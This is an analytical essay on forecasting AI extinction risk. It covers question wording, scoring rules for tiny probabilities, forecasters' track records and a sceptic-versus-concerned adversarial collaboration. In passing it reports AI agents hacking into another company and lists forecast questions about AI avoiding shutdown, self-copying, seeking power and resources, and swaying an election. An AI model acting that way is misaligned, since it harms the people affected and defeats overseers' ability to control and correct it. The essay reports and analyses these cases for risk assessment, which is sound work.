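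The question's format may have influenced the superforecasters' answers for 2100, even though their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was only 0.0001 percent. The graduates also gave a small percentage for 2030, with a median of 0.001 percent, yet their answers for 2100 fell sharply when the question changed.

The superforecasters who judged Joe Carlsmith's six premises in 2023 provide better evidence. Most of their answers were between 25 and 90 percent, a range where people are used to percentages, and the medians multiply to about 0.2 percent. If the percentage format had inflated the XPT superforecasters' 0.38 percent a thousandfold, we might expect the premises to give a much lower figure. But the two questions had different dates and outcomes, and six middling answers can hardly multiply to one in a million, even when the forecaster believes the risk is that low. The comparison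 makes an enormous effect on superforecasters less likely, but it doesn't rule out a factor of three or ten.

Wording may also have affected the answers of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median estimate was higher for loss of control than for AI in general. Grace explains that the survey assigned its versions at random, so the two sets of respondents should have been alike. Wording or chance can therefore apparently change this group's median by a factor of two. But all of these researchers answered in percentages, so nobody knows what they would have written as "1 in X".

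These gaps in the evidence affect some estimates more than others. The public's medians of 2 percent, 15 percent and 1 in 30 million provide almost no evidence of how large the risk is. An expert who has studied the subject for years and can defend an estimate of 3 percent is less likely to abandon that estimate after seeing a list of rare events. An AI researcher who first considers the question on opening a survey is in much the same position as the graduates.

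### Better ways to ask

Researchers can test different wordings by asking about rare events whose frequency they know. Karger's examples are deaths from lightning and from falling fridges. If one format produces answers closer to the true rates than another, researchers have a reason to use it for extinction as well. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, though Karger wasn't sure the finding would hold up. The institute also planned to test top forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers can establish the true probability of an event that has never happened in reality.

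The same questions could be used to train forecasters. A forecaster who guesses the rates of ten rare causes of death and then sees the correct figures learns whether she tends to write 1 in 1,000 when she should write 1 in a million. Ordinary forecasting questions are a poor substitute if she answers them in whole percentages. This training can improve how she uses small probabilities, but it can't give her evidence about AI, so she could still be wrong about AI risk by a factor of a hundred.

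Changing the scale may help too. On a ten-centimetre line from 0 to 100 percent, one percent is a millimetre from the zero end, and all probabilities below 1 in 1,000 fall within a tenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic line of the same length, each centimetre stands for a factor of ten, so one percent is two centimetres from certainty and 1 in 30 million is about seven and a half. But the middle of this line is 1 in 100,000, so people who are unsure may drift towards that figure, just as they drift towards 50 percent on an ordinary scale.

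*Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) examined a compromise, the magnifier scale, which is an ordinary percentage scale with an enlarged section for probabilities between 0 and 1 percent. Its designers hoped it would reduce overestimates of the risk of unlikely health problems. In a separate test on 207 people, researchers compared it with two plain linear scales and with "1 in x". The "1 in x" format did worst on every measure. Answers in that format matched people's own rankings of six events less well and changed more when the same people answered again two weeks later. This is another reason not to treat the graduates' 1 in 30 million as their true opinion.

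A forecaster who only has to compare risks doesn't need to come up with a number from nothing. The institute suggested asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than some reference event, a method borrowed from research on how people judge brightness or loudness. With ten reference events in order of probability, an interviewer can start near the middle and needs at most four comparisons to find the two events on either side of the forecaster's estimate. A single comparison with a 1 in 100 event is enough to show whether she puts the risk below one percent. The starting point might still influence her, so researchers should vary it between respondents and check whether the results change.

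A reader of the institute's plans proposed a similar method, in which respondents would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The same reader suggested showing people what their answers imply. A graduate who gave 2 percent for AI and 5 percent for all causes would learn that she attributes 40 percent of the total risk to AI, and could revise either number. It would also be useful to remind anyone who put the total risk of extinction at 1 in 15 million that asteroids alone may pose a greater risk.

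The description of the disaster needs as much care as the scale. The XPT had questions about the death of a tenth of humanity and about a fall in population below 5,000, but none about outcomes in between. Another reader suspected that many forecasters who answered the extinction question were picturing the loss of 99 to 99.99 percent of people, and recommended adding questions about the intermediate stages. Losses of that size would leave between 80 million and 800,000 survivors, while the tournament's threshold requires the death of about 99.99994 percent. With the added questions, someone who put the chance of fewer than 80 million survivors at 0.5 percent would have to decide how much of that 0.5 percent belongs to disasters that leave fewer than 5,000.

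## Whether 0.1 percent can be told apart from 1 percent

Better wording can help a forecaster write down the number she means, but it can't show whether that number is right. If she means 0.1 percent and a colleague means 1 percent, choosing between them requires evidence that favours one estimate over the other. For ordinary dangers this rare, that usually takes hundreds of outcomes, but for extinction there can be at most one.

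### Counting things that don't happen

The two forecasters might judge 100 unrelated dangers, such as a particular dam bursting this year. One gives each danger a 1 percent chance, the other gives each 0.1 percent, and none of them happens. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance that none happens is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 0.37. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 0.90. The result is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely if the second forecaster is right (this number is called the likelihood ratio). Someone who first thought both forecasters equally likely to be right would now give the second about a 71 percent chance.

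| Independent events, none of which happens | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 15 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 92 |

An event that happens is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't, because it is ten times as likely at 1 percent as at 0.1 percent. If one of 100 dangers came true and the other 99 didn't, the record would favour a forecaster who gave each danger a 1 percent chance over one who gave each 0.1 percent, by about four to one.

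Seismologists face the same problem, even though earthquakes recur. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests whether different scoring rules can identify the better forecast for events with a true probability of 0.1 percent, using between 2,000 and 20,000 observations. It recommends that researchers check, before they look at any results, whether the data they expect to have could distinguish the forecasts.

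Waiting to see whether humanity survives is not a practical way to tell a 0.1 percent risk of extinction from a 1 percent risk. If humanity reaches 2100, someone who had considered the two figures equally likely should give the lower one a 50.2 percent chance of being right. Collecting 300 such results, at one per century, would take 30,000 years, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

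Few forecasters have long enough records even on ordinary subjects. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 separate questions, and reports that the project that first identified superforecasters needed nine months to collect enough answers. Distinguishing 0.1 from 1 percent takes several times as many questions, all about very unlikely events.

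### Scores near zero

Tournaments usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, reporting 1 percent instead worsens a forecaster's expected score by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

Reporting 1 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by about 0.00008. Reporting 60 percent when the truth is 50 worsens it by 0.01, about 120 times as much. A forecaster who wants to win should therefore spend nearly all her time on close elections rather than rare disasters.

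*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a more extreme example. Of 100 questions, 50 are as uncertain as coin tosses and 50 are about events that happen 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows exactly which rare events will happen, but nothing about the uncertain questions, gets an average score of 0.125. A second forecaster, who knows only the 5 percent rate for the rare events, can get the same score with modest skill on the uncertain questions, by sorting them into those with about a 72 percent chance of happening and those with about a 28 percent chance.

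The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and worse scores are more negative.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.6 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 | −0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999998 | −13.8 | −0.000001 |
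| 0 | 1 | Minus infinity | 0 |

The Brier score depends on differences in percentage points, so it barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. The log score depends on ratios. If the event happens, each tenfold reduction in the forecast probability adds about 2.3 points to the penalty. Tetlock recommends the log score for existential risks partly for this reason. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, and no later forecasts can make up for that, as they could under the Brier score.

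Under the log score, reporting 1 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent adds about a third as much expected penalty as reporting 60 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. Reporting 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent adds about twice as much as the reverse error. The Brier score penalizes these two errors equally.

The log score gives forecasters a better reason to care about small probabilities, but it can't shorten the wait for evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 events a 0.1 percent chance, another gives each 1 percent, and none of the events happens. Their total log scores then differ by 0.9, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 2.5.

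### What superforecasters' records cover

The tournaments that made superforecasters famous avoided rare events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the organisers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. Easier questions, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day, couldn't have shown who was good at forecasting, because almost everyone would have answered them correctly.

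Tetlock and colleagues were replying to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and others, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it offered little information about extreme events. They defended its value for ordinary questions but conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. At the time, nobody had tested whether the methods could produce teams that were good at judging extreme risks, so neither side knew how rare events had to be before the methods stopped helping.

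Some evidence comes from forecasts of unlikely outcomes on ordinary questions. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) compared superforecasters with users of a public forecasting site on 108 questions about subjects such as elections, economics and COVID-19. When the public users gave forecasts near zero, averaging 0.4 percent, the outcomes happened 6.5 percent of the time, or 16 times as often as predicted. Superforecasters didn't show this overconfidence. Across the whole probability scale, their forecasts differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the public users.

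Karvetski, who wrote the analysis for a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, concludes that people can take the superforecasters' probabilities at face value. That is reasonable for a forecast of 30 percent, but their average error of 1.4 percentage points is larger than the gap between 0.1 and 1 percent. The error near zero may be much smaller than the average, but even with an error of half a point, the true figure behind a forecast of 0.1 percent could be 0.6 percent, six times higher. The superforecasters made almost 60,000 forecasts, but most were updates to their answers to the same 108 questions, so there were far fewer independent outcomes.

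A forecaster can be well calibrated near zero without much insight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1 percent chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so her calibration is perfect. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5 percent to each of the rest. One in five of her 10 percent forecasts comes true, so she looks badly calibrated.

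*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes tests that can show whether forecasts make extreme outcomes too likely or too unlikely, but these tests still need outcomes to check the forecasts against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that forecasters can't become calibrated on the arrival of human-level AI itself, and suggests tracking their accuracy on milestones 6 to 24 months away. The calibration problem is even worse for extinction.

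### Bets that nobody could collect

Prediction markets can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction as they are for election results, because a ticket that pays $1,000 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, however likely extinction is.

The opposite ticket pays $1,000 in 2100 if humanity survives. It pays in every future where anyone could spend the money, so a trader who cares only about spending it should treat the payment as certain. The price would then depend mainly on interest rates. At 4 percent a year, $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $55 in 2026. Even if traders lowered the price to reflect extinction risk, the difference between a 0.1 and a 1 percent risk would change it by about 50 cents, while raising the interest rate from 4 to 4.1 percent would lower it by almost $4.

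A worried person could instead borrow money from a sceptic and promise to repay it with a premium if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a borrower who puts the risk at 1 percent should be willing to repay up to $101.01 on a $100 loan, and a lender who puts it at 0.1 percent should ask for at least $100.10. The 91-cent difference is unlikely to compensate the lender for the risk that the borrower never pays.

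Prizes for accuracy also work poorly on questions about distant dates, so for those questions the XPT's organisers relied on reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

*Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea behind this method, which is that if forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on 1,284 people, who predicted quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. One group could win money for being close to the actual results, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third by random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second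 measure, based on each person's whole range of predictions, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group paid for actual accuracy.

The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the participants were predicting familiar quantities with plenty of recent data, so someone who looked for the right answer would probably also find the panel's answer. Forecasters of extinction have no such data to make their estimates converge.

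Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, and people can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues propose including someone the others know to be diligent, but this assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. Participants in the XPT still disagreed about AI after four months of debate, which suggests that the assumption doesn't hold for AI.

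A forecaster also has a reason to ignore evidence that others won't see. Karger and colleagues answer that somebody in a large team will probably find it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of reading an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. This reply works for facts that anyone would recognise as important, but less well for an argument that most of the team would read and wrongly dismiss.

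Tetlock acknowledges that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. For small probabilities, the shared mistake could simply be rounding. If a forecaster expects the other team to answer 1 percent because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero, she does best to predict 1 percent, even if she has excellent reasons to believe 0.1 percent. The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* also penalises the squared distance from other people's forecasts, so, like the Brier score, it barely distinguishes 0.1 percent from 1 percent. Organisers could fix this by measuring the distance in orders of magnitude, but the score would still measure agreement between forecasters.

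### When people can know a tiny probability

A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, so a ticket has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot. We can calculate this without watching millions of draws because the organisers designed the lottery to make every result equally likely.

For other dangers, statisticians can calculate even a tiny risk to each person because they have many deaths to count. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million and in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. In a population of 300 million, those rates mean about 38 deaths a year from floods and 33 from earthquakes.

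Asteroid experts can estimate the risk of large impacts by extending the pattern of small ones, but their estimates still vary. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, cites a calculation from impacts on the Moon that puts the risk of extinction over the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Toby Ord's figure is 1 in a million, and Rowe and Beard's is about 1 in 100,000. The highest estimate is 3,000 times the lowest, but all three are far below 0.1 percent, so the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the risk is below one percent.

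Engineers can calculate the risk of failures that nobody has seen by measuring the parts of a system. Suppose a cooling system needs only one of its three pumps, and tests show that each pump fails once in 100 starts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million starts. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood has disabled all three, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times what the engineers calculated, even if they measured every pump perfectly.

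AI risk lacks most of what makes it possible to calculate such small probabilities. Its possible outcomes have not been made equally likely, as those of a lottery are, and there are no past AI takeovers to count. Researchers have measured how much rarer large asteroids are than small ones, but they have not done the same for AI incidents. Developers can test their safeguards one at a time, but a system clever enough to get past one might get past all of them. The systems also change so quickly that a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to the next.

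### Wrong by a percentage point

A rule of thumb from online debates about charity is that most real-world probability estimates may be wrong by a percentage point or so. A project with a 1.5 percent chance of saving 100,000 years of healthy life saves 1,500 years on average, which is better than a project certain to save 1,000. But if the true chance could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 percent, the average could be from 500 to 2,500 years, and the certain project might be the better one.

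The rule makes sense only for probabilities that come from judgment or an untested model, as those for AI do. It doesn't apply to the odds of lotteries or lightning, which people know far more precisely.

Another objection is that errors in both directions cancel out, so the best estimate for the project is still 1.5 percent. At 0.1 percent they can't cancel in the same way, because the true probability can be a full point higher but not a full point lower. If a forecaster thought that every value between 0 and 1.1 percent was equally likely, she should report the average, 0.55 percent. She can defend 0.1 percent only if she thinks the higher values are much less likely than the lower ones, and for that she needs reasons to trust her judgment to within less than a percentage point.

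Some sceptics make a similar argument about much smaller numbers. They say people can hardly tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million when the subject is this speculative. An estimate of 1 in a million may mean little more than "I don't believe this", and the true risk might be far lower. This matters because someone who takes either figure literally might think AI safety worth working on, since so many lives are at stake.

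To get from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million by reasoning, a forecaster needs roughly three more obstacles to catastrophe, each with only a one in ten chance of failing even if the others have failed. She may be able to name three, but she can't measure how often they would fail together. If she can't tell the two figures apart, she has no more reason to treat the risk as negligible than to treat it as 1 in 1,000.

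Morris reports that some advocates of precaution would treat a forecast of 0.000001 percent as if it were 0.001 percent unless forecasters can show that they know the difference. One reader replied that people probably write 0.001 percent when they mean 0.000001 percent more often than the reverse, because they seldom think about events as rare as one in 100 million. If so, the rule would further exaggerate many risks that people have already overestimated. Tetlock and colleagues add that if nobody can separate plausible dangers from implausible ones, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology.

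### What comparisons can still do

People can sometimes compare risks that they can't estimate directly. In the interview with Ezra Karger that Rodriguez and Harris published, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so one comparison reduced her error from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4. Karger warned that such comparisons might not help on average, and the risk from lightning is much more similar to the risk from bee stings than any known risk is to the risk from AI.

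Comparisons between a forecaster's own answers can also be accurate even if all the answers are wrong in the same way. The LEAP experts' median estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 were 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. If both were ten times too high, the correct figures would be 0.2 and 1 percent, but the risk would still be five times as high with rapid progress.

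Stern distinguishes calibration, which concerns the size of probabilities, from discrimination, which concerns their order. He suggests reading Ord's estimates as a ranking of dangers, with AI above climate change and climate change above asteroids. But Stern himself would place AI much lower, and without outcomes nobody can check a ranking either. A ranking also can't show that AI is below one percent unless it includes a danger already known to have a probability near one percent.

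Forecasters can also work partly with larger probabilities, which they have more experience estimating. Tetlock proposes diagrams that divide an unlikely outcome into conditional steps, so that people don't have to start with a tiny number. Three steps at 10 percent each give 0.1 percent, and three at about 22 percent each give 1 percent. It takes about 20 events that all fail to happen to distinguish a 10 percent chance from a 22 percent chance, and about 300 to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent equally well. This helps only with steps that forecasters can test before a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith and the superforecasters of 2023 disagreed most about whether a trillion-dollar AI failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and nobody can test that until such a failure has happened.

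## What track records and near-term events say about who is right

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the people who made such forecasts also predicted smaller events. By mid-2025, answers were known for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, on subjects from AI benchmarks to carbon capture and nuclear weapons. If either the superforecasters or the experts had been clearly better at these, that would be some reason to trust their forecasts for 2100.

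### Answers to 38 questions from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and chance could explain the small difference. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

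The equal scores conceal different mistakes. On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they had given to the actual results:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
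| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the scores rose together because the same kind of model improved on all four measures, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Someone who had thought both groups equally likely to be right about the speed of AI progress might now give the experts a 70 to 80 percent chance of being right.

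The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and carbon capture expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were right. They may have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology.

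Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Predicting no change works well when most questions concern rare events or slow-moving quantities, as many of these did, but it would have missed all four AI results. So the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly has a good record in general but a poor one on what AI can do.

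None of this shows whose estimate of the danger is better. The institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a modest link, but the results don't support the idea that better forecasters put the risk lower.

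A forecaster can also misjudge how fast AI will progress without misjudging how dangerous it will be. Someone who expected cars to spread slowly could still have been right about how often they would crash. The superforecasters' error about speed casts doubt on their low estimate of the risk by 2100 only to the extent that the estimate depended on AI arriving late.

### Later forecasts

More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies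 had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median predictions with the results. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Respondents were also fairly close on two other benchmarks, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. People can apparently extrapolate a trend one year ahead, even if they underestimate progress over longer periods.

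Commentators draw opposite lessons from this record. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits dismissing early warnings partly because only a small community took them seriously. Matthews had assumed that scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing if a huge change were coming, but now thinks they are not good enough at prediction to justify that assumption. This weakens the argument for ignoring the warnings because of their source.

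In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania agrees that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Predicting that AI will transform the world goes further than predicting that it will improve, and predicting catastrophe goes further still. The successful forecasts therefore support the first step in the argument for catastrophe much more than the later ones.

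### Eight weeks of argument

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it worked together to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below one percent in the XPT, and the organisers expected the concerned participants to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped choose the concerned group.

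The organisers wanted to answer critics who thought the XPT's participants hadn't really engaged with one another. They gave the sceptics background reading on AI risk and arranged question sessions with specialists, including some from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which each tried to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

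| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate contributed little even to this small change. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after GPT-4 was released, just before the study.

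Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader argued that a complicated argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough. Another noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the point that survival might require many things to go right, which the concerned group had listed among its main arguments. Both observations are fair, but the organisers selected people who disagreed, so their failure to converge is weaker evidence of how persuasive the arguments would be to someone undecided.

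Both sides expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that surpasses people in more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work. The concerned group's median was 88 percent, close to the sceptics' 90. The wider set of bad outcomes, on which their thousand-year totals were also close, included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in how people rate their lives. The sceptics spread this risk over the centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100:

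| Chance of at least one such outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the periods need not add up to the total.)

The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics expected many important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and companies or governments to hold some systems back. Two sceptics also doubted that AI could learn much more from text. Someone whose low risk estimate depended on such limits has more reason to reconsider after the progress since 2023 than someone who mainly thinks killing everyone is difficult.

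### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events, nearly all by 2030, that might change people's estimates. They turned the best suggestions into questions and forecast how likely each event was and what the risk by 2100 would be if it happened. A question ranked highly if its answer would change people's estimates a lot on average, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

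A consistent sceptic can't expect her estimate of the risk to rise much. If she thought there was a 20 percent chance of news that would raise it to 1 percent, her estimate would already have to be at least 0.2 percent. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can give such news at most a 10 percent chance.

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can acquire resources, plan how to copy itself, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1 percent chance by 2030. This question was the most useful for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

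For a typical pair, learning whether testers found the three abilities would still close only about one percentage point of the gap. The sceptic put the risk at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant put it at 22.9 percent. If testers found the abilities, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent while the sceptic's would barely move, widening the gap. If testers didn't find them, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4 percent. Both thought this second outcome more likely, so on average the gap would narrow slightly.

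The table gives each group's medians for this and other questions. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.1 percent and the concerned group's was 25 percent.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% | Some related behaviour, but not the full finding |
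| AI causes a disaster, then a larger one | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% | No known case |
| AI sways an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% | No known case |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% | Not due until 2030 |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% | Not due until 2030 |
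| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% | Relevant behaviour seen; full conditions unclear |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% | No sign of it |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% | No |
| Two great powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% | No |
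| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 19% | 0.2% | 33% | 26% | Close |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% | Yes |

The mathematics question, which covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, has the clearest answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The sceptics had given such a result twice the probability that the concerned group had. They had also said that it would hardly change their estimates, so a sceptic whose estimate has barely moved since the proof is being consistent.

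AI is also close to matching the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in mid-2026 that parity was about six months away, and several people in the field expected it sooner. But reaching parity would also only double the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

The question about self-copying matters more and is harder to judge. The swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 is a real example of AI taking drastic action to reach a goal. But the question requires testers to find all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems can't cause humanity to lose control, which suggests that AI hadn't yet met that standard when the report appeared.

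Even a finding that an AI has dangerous abilities might not persuade everyone. One sceptic pointed out that the AI might barely have them, might never use them outside a test, and might frighten people into building better safeguards. Such a finding would reassure some concerned participants, because it would mean that testers had caught the danger in time.

The groups also disagreed about whom to believe. For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 percent, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Learning from like-minded people is sensible if they have seen new evidence, but it can also keep two groups in disagreement indefinitely.

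People may also not know what will change their minds. Concerned participants who spent ten minutes on the question about two escalating disasters gave a median risk of 37 percent if those disasters happened. When they spent an hour on a more detailed version, the median was 17 percent, which was below their starting estimate. Several had also lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI, even though the group generally didn't expect particular policies to change its forecasts much. The sceptics' prediction that their own estimate would rise to 1 percent is therefore a rough guide to how they would react.

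### Better questions

To find more useful questions, the institute also interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually, asking which events would greatly change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new estimate of the risk on each branch. The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews and asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their minds.

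They then compared some of the questions from the interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. To the superforecasters, knowing the answer would be worth about 6 percent as much as knowing whether AI causes extinction. The most informative popular question, about success in making superintelligent AI safe, was worth 0.28 percent as much.

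Another high-ranking question was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year. The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm like this one. Experts valued these too, along with questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI.

The samples were small, and the superforecasters had to make many of their forecasts very quickly. Still, the focus on concrete harm matches what the sceptics said in 2023. It also explains why years of rising benchmark scores can leave the sceptics' estimates almost unchanged. Many of them already expected AI to become more capable, but they doubt that it will try to harm people or that people will fail to stop it.

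### What this means for a sceptic today

Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median member of each group on the LEAP panel gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. The definition covers only mental work and requires AI to outperform most professionals at a reasonable cost. If the panel does reach that agreement, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

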